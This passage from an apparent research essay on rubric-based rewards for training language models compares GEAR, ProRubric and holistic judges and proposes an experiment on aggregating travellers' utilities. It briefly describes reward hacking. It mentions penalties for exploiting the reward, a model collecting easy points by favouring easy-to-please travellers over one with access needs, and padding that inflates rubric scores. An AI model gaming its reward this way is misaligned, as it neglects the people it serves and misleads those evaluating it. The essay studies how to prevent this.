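where pᵢ is the judge's score and λⱼ is the share of the credit that survives if prerequisite j fails. This share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. Suppose a response scores 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.3 for factual accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite. The score for evidence drops to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

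The researchers trained two models on medical, writing and legal tasks and averaged their scores over three benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.4 with the plain sum and 72.6 with GEAR, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.6 and 73.9. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred the GEAR model's response in 73 per cent of the pairs that weren't ties. Writing the same conditions into the text of the criteria and then using the plain sum gave much of the same benefit, with an average of 70.2 for the two models, compared with 66.5 for the original criteria and 73.3 for GEAR.

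A stricter version, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails, did worse than the plain sum, with averages of 64.0 and 64.1. Some other methods are even stricter. *CARE* (2026) sets the entire reward to zero if a response breaks any of its rules against exploiting the reward. Yu and colleagues do the same if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

Strict gates hurt in GEAR's experiments, while all-or-nothing groups helped in ProRubric's. This may be because ProRubric's judge reads a group of related criteria together and gives one verdict, whereas errors accumulate when a program multiplies separate verdicts. If a judge is right 90 per cent of the time on each of eight criteria, and its errors are independent, a perfect response passes all eight only 43 per cent of the time. Strictness also doesn't seem to explain ProRubric's gains, because a version with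 partial credit for each group reached nearly the same appropriateness (36.3).

GEAR shows that other explicit formulas can work better than a weighted sum. But Lv and colleagues didn't train a model on a judge's overall scores, so their results don't show whether a better formula would beat those scores.

### When one person's gain pays for another's loss

Compensation between criteria is a mistake in the reward, because no developer wants a remark about whiplash to make up for a missing warning. A weighted sum of people's utilities, however, is designed to let one person's gain compensate for another's loss. Equal weights favour plan P over plan Q because the gains to B and C outweigh A's loss. Harsanyi's argument supports this kind of exchange, and a developer who objects to it needs a different aggregation rule.

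The incentive to collect easy points could also lead a model to favor people who are easy to please. It might learn to satisfy B, who only wants a good restaurant, and neglect A, who needs a route without stairs. The medical experiments make this plausible, but they can't show how often it would happen, because only one person received each answer.

Compensation can also occur within a single traveller's utility. Suppose A has four firm requirements and the judge uses the share that a plan meets as A's utility. A plan that meets three scores 0.75, even if the fourth is that A cannot climb and the plan includes a climb. ProRubric's groups fit well here because they require A's essential needs to be met together. This measures more accurately how well the plan serves A, without comparing A's interests with B's.

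Grouping requirements across travellers, so that a plan earns a reward only when it meets everyone's essential needs, in effect gives each traveller a veto. That may be fair, but it can leave the model little to learn from. When ProRubric merged all the criteria into one group, every response received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled groups of responses, so their GRPO advantages were zero.

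GEAR's links would also mean something different if they connected two people's utilities. Suppose a developer made A's utility a strong prerequisite for B's. B's adjusted score would be 0.95 × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.2) = 0.494 under plan P and 0.70 × (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.2) = 0.504 under plan Q. B would appear to prefer Q, even though B's own utility is higher under P (0.95 versus 0.70). Unless B's enjoyment really does depend on A's, the link just gives A priority, and that priority is wrongly presented as a fact about B.

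### Why the findings conflict

The holistic judge in the rubric experiments had criteria written for each question, while the direct judge that Zheng and colleagues used had only five general aspects to consider. That direct judge is more like the one that Gunjal and colleagues tested without a rubric, which trained worse models than their judge with a rubric. DecompR's advantage over direct scoring may therefore partly reflect its more specific instructions.

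The travel results also agree with the rubric studies more than they first appear to. Like the rubrics, the checklist in the travel experiment was a weighted sum of many yes-or-no answers, and it trained a model with slightly lower group utility than the holistic judge's direct scoring did. The method that beat the judge used a separate utility for each person, based largely on tools and programmed checks.

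Dependence between criteria could explain much of the remaining conflict. A judge that reads the whole answer can recognize that a correct detail is useless without the main recommendation, while a plain sum still adds credit for that detail. Different people's utilities seldom depend on each other in this way, so a holistic judge should have less of an advantage once each traveller has a single, well-estimated utility.

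A judge might also do better because it treats some criteria as essential. The editing test on medical answers only partly supports this idea.

| Edit to the answer | Change in weighted sum | Change in holistic score |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | +1.4 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.0 |

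The holistic judge was much better at ignoring padding and penalising a harmful suggestion, but its score barely changed when the key recommendation was removed. If judges of group plans behave similarly, they may miss that a plan lacks the one thing a traveller cannot do without.

Holistic scoring could work better than an explicit formula for one user but worse for a large group. The rubric experiments involved one user per answer, whereas the variance of holistic scores in the travel experiment grew with the size of the group.

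*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues more generally against overall verdicts. When a judge compares two responses overall, differences on the other criteria obscure the difference on any one. By the paper's informal estimate, when a verdict covers K equally weighted criteria, the signal about each shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K². If the same held with people in place of criteria, the signal about one traveller would be about 16 times weaker in a group of eight than in a group of two. But a weighted sum also mixes the criteria, so this mainly supports judging and rewarding one criterion at a time.

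### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The existing experiments simultaneously change how each person is scored and how those scores are combined. A better experiment would vary the two separately, on the same travel tasks, for groups of one, two, three, five and eight people.

The developer could score the plan for each traveller either by adding up the requirements it meets or by asking a judge for one overall verdict on how well it serves that person. The developer could then combine the travellers' scores using equal weights, a soft minimum, or a judge that sees the scores and the travellers' profiles but not the plan. Another reward would come from a judge that reads the plan, the profiles and everyone's requirements, and gives one score for the whole group. All these judges should have the same list of requirements and the same tools, so that none has an advantage from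 extra information.

The developer would train the same starting model on each reward several times. People in the travellers' position would then rate the plans, and the results would include the average rating, the lowest rating in each group and the length of the plans. The explanations predict different outcomes:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Requirements depend on one another | Overall verdicts on each traveller beat sums of requirements, even for one traveller and under every way of combining them |
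| Judges protect people whose essential needs a plan misses | The judge that sees only scores and profiles beats equal weights, especially on the lowest rating |
| Presentation noise grows with the group | The judge that scores the whole group does well for two travellers but falls behind the formulas for eight |

More than one of these could be true. If the first and third both hold, the best reward would use a judge's overall verdict for each traveller and an explicit formula to combine the verdicts.
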